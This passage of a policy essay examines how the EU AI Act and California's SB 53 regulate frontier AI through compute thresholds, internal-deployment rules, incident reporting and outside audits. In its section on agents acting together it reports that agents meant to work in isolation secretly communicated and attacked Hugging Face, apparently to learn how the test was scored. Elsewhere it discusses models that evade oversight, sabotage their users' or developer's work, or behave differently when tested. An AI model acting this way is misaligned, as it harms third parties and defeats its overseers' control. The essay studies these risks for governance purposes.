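| Other tests | The Commission can add models below the threshold | The heaviest duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| The invented model | Covered | Not covered |
| Main duties on a released model | Evaluate it and reduce systemic risks | Publish a report on it |
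| Internal use | Unclear for a model that never reaches the market | Assess the risks and send summaries to the state |
| Serious incidents | Report without undue delay | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The estimate covers only the first stage of training. If the developer spent another 3 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for completing tasks, SB 53 would count those too, and the total of 1.02 × 10²⁶ would bring the model within the law. Giving the model a web browser, access to a company's email and more time to work on each answer would not change the total. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including using extra computing power while the model answers.

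The number of copies doesn't affect the total either. The hypothetical model needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations to write one token. At 50 tokens a second each, 100,000 copies would perform as many operations in seven months as the training took. Neither threshold includes those operations, although the Commission can consider the number of users when it decides whether to add a model below the threshold.

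A compute threshold fits the prediction only partly. It attaches duties to a model, but those duties depend on how the developer made it, much as the EU's crop rules depend on how a developer made a plant. An official with only the finished file could count the model's parameters but could not tell how much text the developer had trained it on.

### Capable models below the Californian threshold

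In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell whether a model exceeds that threshold unless the developer tells them.

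In *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, backslashN (2026) relayed a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. backslashN called the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller clusters might be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic had referred only to most of its models, so the strongest ones may have used more.

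Under California's SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training a single model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it must then follow the law's rules on frontier models. But it could still release a capable model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations without having to publish a report on it.

Thresholds also become less effective as training methods improve. Nesov guessed that methods new in 2026 cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds. If so, a model that once would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations would now take 8 × 10²⁵, and would fall below SB 53's threshold despite being just as capable. Legislators foresaw this problem. The European Commission can itself change the EU threshold, while California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027, which only the legislature can adopt.

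In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in training methods. But Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it also would not reflect gains from that later stage.

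### Models that never leave the company

The AI Act's duties on developers begin when they place a model on the EU market, and the Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. Its preamble excludes some purely internal uses from the duties on models, but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. If a company never released its best model, the company and a regulator could each cite the preamble to support opposite views on whether the duties apply.

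For models that do reach the market, the duties begin before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. The risks it must assess include those from development as well as use.

Internal use matters because a developer's own agents may work on its code and computers and help to build the next model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers unreleased models and considers how misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend) might lead to catastrophe. For the kinds of misalignment it examines, the report rates catastrophic harm through customers' use as unlikely compared with harm through use inside the company. A law triggered only by release would therefore not cover the route that Anthropic considers more likely to lead to such a catastrophe.

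SB 53 does address internal use. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including those from their own use of their models, such as the chance that a model gets around human oversight. They are also legally required to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. The public does not see these summaries.

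The prediction therefore fails for internal deployment in California, where the duties on released models and on internal use took effect together. The delay was only five months even when counted from August 2025, when the EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply. For housing advertisements, the gap between the first rule on the message and the first rule on its delivery was far longer.

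British policy does not fit the prediction either. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that in 2022 the government took the view that "we should regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself". It directed existing regulators to govern AI at the point of use and left the development of advanced models unregulated. A government elected in 2024 promised to close that gap but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote. The British approach ignored the trained model altogether, which suggests that established agencies and familiar subjects guided policy more than visibility did.

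### Agents acting together

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each meant to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the software scored the test.

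The agents divided up the work and reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk but produced information for the others. A tester who gave the same task to one isolated agent would have seen none of this cooperation. Testing every combination is impractical, because 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs, not counting larger groups.

The investigation depended on OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and had the right to redact non-public information. They did receive more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts, but these were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they described as "often-unreliable".

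Agents can also behave less safely when they work in teams on ordinary tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues, in *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), studied agents on software and consulting tasks and attributed much of the difference between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. Teams did better when one agent was the designated safety lead or when a coordinator published a safety specification.

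These remedies are easier to write into a rule than the behaviour they prevent. An inspector could check whether a team of agents had a safety lead, even if she could not predict what the team would do. But neither the AI Act nor SB 53 expressly requires developers to test agents in groups. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, lists collusion with other AI systems among the possible sources of risk. Hung and colleagues found that American federal documents seldom mention the subject.

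On 30 September, less than 12 weeks after the attack began, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", at which METR's president testified (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The attack fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event well because it had a date, a named victim and a sudden onset. The gradual failure to check one another's work that Srinivasan and colleagues measured has none of these features.

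To learn from less dramatic cases, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder. Investigators would examine how a model's training and working conditions led to the misbehaviour. Ideally, independent researchers would do this work or at least review it. SB 53 already requires reports of critical safety incidents, but from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised and aggregated information, which may show that incidents are becoming more common without showing why.

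### Harm without an incident

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through a single incident involving certain dangerous acts by a model. This gives companies and officials something definite to look for, but it probably leaves out harm that reaches the same total through many small incidents. If thieves used a model to take $100 from each of 20 million people in unrelated frauds, the losses would total $2 billion, but each incident would involve only $100.

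Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe had already described this blind spot in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They objected to the habit of dividing AI risks into accidents and misuse. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, when a system fails or someone uses it maliciously. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which considers how technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. For example, AI that is better at locating missiles and submarines could make a government fear losing its nuclear weapons in a first strike. In a crisis, its leaders might then be quicker to launch, even though every system had worked as intended and nobody had misused one.

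Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) applies a similar idea to the collapse of civilisation. A "decisive" risk involves one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An "accumulative" risk grows as smaller harms, including manipulation, insecurity and economic disruption, make society less able to recover from shocks. If a society can survive a shock of size 10 today, and accumulated damage lowers that limit by 1 each year, it would survive a shock of size 6 after three years but not after five. Investigators who studied only the shock could not explain why the outcomes differed.

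In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could slowly lose influence over economies, cultures and governments without anyone breaking a law or losing control of a model. They argue that these systems serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. A company that replaces an employee with AI saves money, and its competitors feel pressure to do the same. If enough companies do this, a government may come to rely on taxes from a few AI companies and have less reason to listen to its citizens, as can happen in states that live on oil revenue. The changes also reinforce one another, since companies that gain wealth can use it to influence culture and law.

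One objection is that people who no longer work could still vote, own shares and consult AI advisers that warn them about a loss of influence. That would slow the process if the advisers were reliable. But votes and property depend on courts and governments, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to come under pressure. Another objection comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the pace at which people and organisations change limits how fast AI can spread. That would leave more time to adapt.

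The theories are also hard to test. Almost any decline in trust or wages could count as a sign of accumulating risk, and AI is rarely the only possible cause. A legislator who accepted the theories would still not know what a rule should cover, what should trigger it or who should be responsible. Taxes, labour law and competition law can address parts of the problem without naming AI, so governments may be acting even without a special statute. Even so, the prediction holds best for gradual harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe published their argument five years before the EU adopted the AI Act and six years before California adopted a definition that depends on a single incident.

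### What outsiders learn from a safety framework

AI companies began to document their processes before most laws required it. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, describing how they planned to manage risk as their models became more capable. Most risk management remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had started to require some practices by law. These frameworks resemble the hazard analysis plans that food plants write, and they also risk becoming mere paperwork.

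Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with the law, separate from its main safety policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety, complained that this framework was weaker and had no binding provisions on internal deployment. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility. A company can therefore satisfy a duty to write about internal use while binding itself to do little. Calvin also criticised a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

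METR's reviews of Anthropic offer the best evidence on whether outsiders can judge a process from such documents. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) assessed the company's claim that catastrophic risk from its models' misalignment was low. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

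Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was "relatively lightweight", since it relied on the report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process.

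Anthropic then increased METR's access, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. The company explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some information could help malicious users or was commercially sensitive. It had also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators.

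METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the deeper access, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information that could speed up other developers.

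The closer METR got to the process, the less of its evidence it could publish. Readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR is independent and competent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and not independent enough. It has about 35 employees, some of whom have strong social ties to staff at AI companies. It refuses cash from those companies but accepts free use of their models, which was worth about $400,000 during the OpenAI investigation.

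Gyges treats METR's lack of legal authority as the least of these problems, but it may be the most serious. Anthropic can end the arrangement, whereas a meat plant cannot dismiss its inspector. The charge of dependence is less convincing, because METR has published criticism of Anthropic's report. Changes have also sometimes followed outside review. After METR (2026) reviewed the February version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developer's work, Anthropic supplied a revised version on 3 March.

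Even with better access, reviewers would still need a standard to apply. A food inspector can compare an oven's log with the temperature that kills *E. coli*. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that no equivalent exists for the loss of control over AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and training may only teach models to do well on the tests. Cotra, one of METR's own investigators, worries that discussion of auditing has moved faster than the science. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

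Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how a company divides its computing power. All three describe a process, as does the variance measure in Meta's housing settlement. A regulator could ask every developer for the same figures, but companies would first have to agree on what counts as research done by AI.

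Outside reviewers can also examine internal deployment at several competing companies at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) did this in a pilot assessment of the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged that the report disclosed any redactions important to its conclusions. Participation was voluntary, however, so a company with something to hide could have declined.

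### Regulating the developer

If the danger lies in what a company does with all its models, the law could regulate the company itself. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made this case in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), where they suggested that duties could depend on a characteristic of the developer, such as its spending on AI research, instead of on the operations behind a particular model. Bank supervisors similarly examine a bank's conduct as a whole, without waiting for it to launch a product.

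A rule based on the developer's spending would end the argument over the invented model's 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations. If the developer spent enough, the duties would apply whether it released the model, gave it new tools or ran 100,000 copies for its own research. The developer would also be responsible for how its agents behaved in groups. SB 53 partly follows this approach by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but they must also have trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold.

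A spending trigger could also miss a small company that copies a leading model's methods cheaply. It gives officials wide access to a firm's secrets and requires staff who understand them. Ritchie and colleagues favour something similar for Britain, with a regulator that would oversee the most advanced AI development according to general principles. Like other standards, those principles would be flexible but vague.

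Firm-based rules do little about gradual disempowerment. If thousands of employers each replace some of their staff with AI, no developer has chosen the overall result, and inspecting the largest developer would not reveal it. Interactions between AI agents from different companies pose the same problem on a smaller scale.

### Thresholds as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend compute thresholds as a way to select models for closer examination, but they would rely on other evidence to decide which safeguards those models need. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, when no one can yet test what the model can do. The estimate is also easy to calculate, and only wealthy companies reach the threshold, so the rules spare students and small firms.

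Suppose developers release 1,000 models a year, ten of them dangerous, and a full review costs $1 million per model. Reviewing them all would cost $1 billion. If a threshold selects 20 models, including eight of the dangerous ones, officials can find those eight for $20 million. Finding the other two by reviewing the remaining 980 models would cost another $980 million. A crude filter is good value in this case, for much the same reason that a rule about outputs can work better than a rule about processes when officials have poor access to the processes.

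The threshold becomes less useful as methods improve. If it later selects only three of the ten dangerous models, the reviews still cost $20 million, and officials may not notice that they are missing more of them. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Kaplan's disclosure supports the part of her argument about compute and ability, at least for a fixed threshold.

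In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, warning that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold. The vetoed bill would have exposed developers to more liability, while SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, and a mistaken threshold does less damage when it triggers a report than when it triggers a ban.

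Regulators can reduce the damage further by also covering models on grounds other than compute. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold because of its abilities or reach, including after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission could then consider the invented developer's later tools and 100,000 copies, but only if someone outside the company learned about them.
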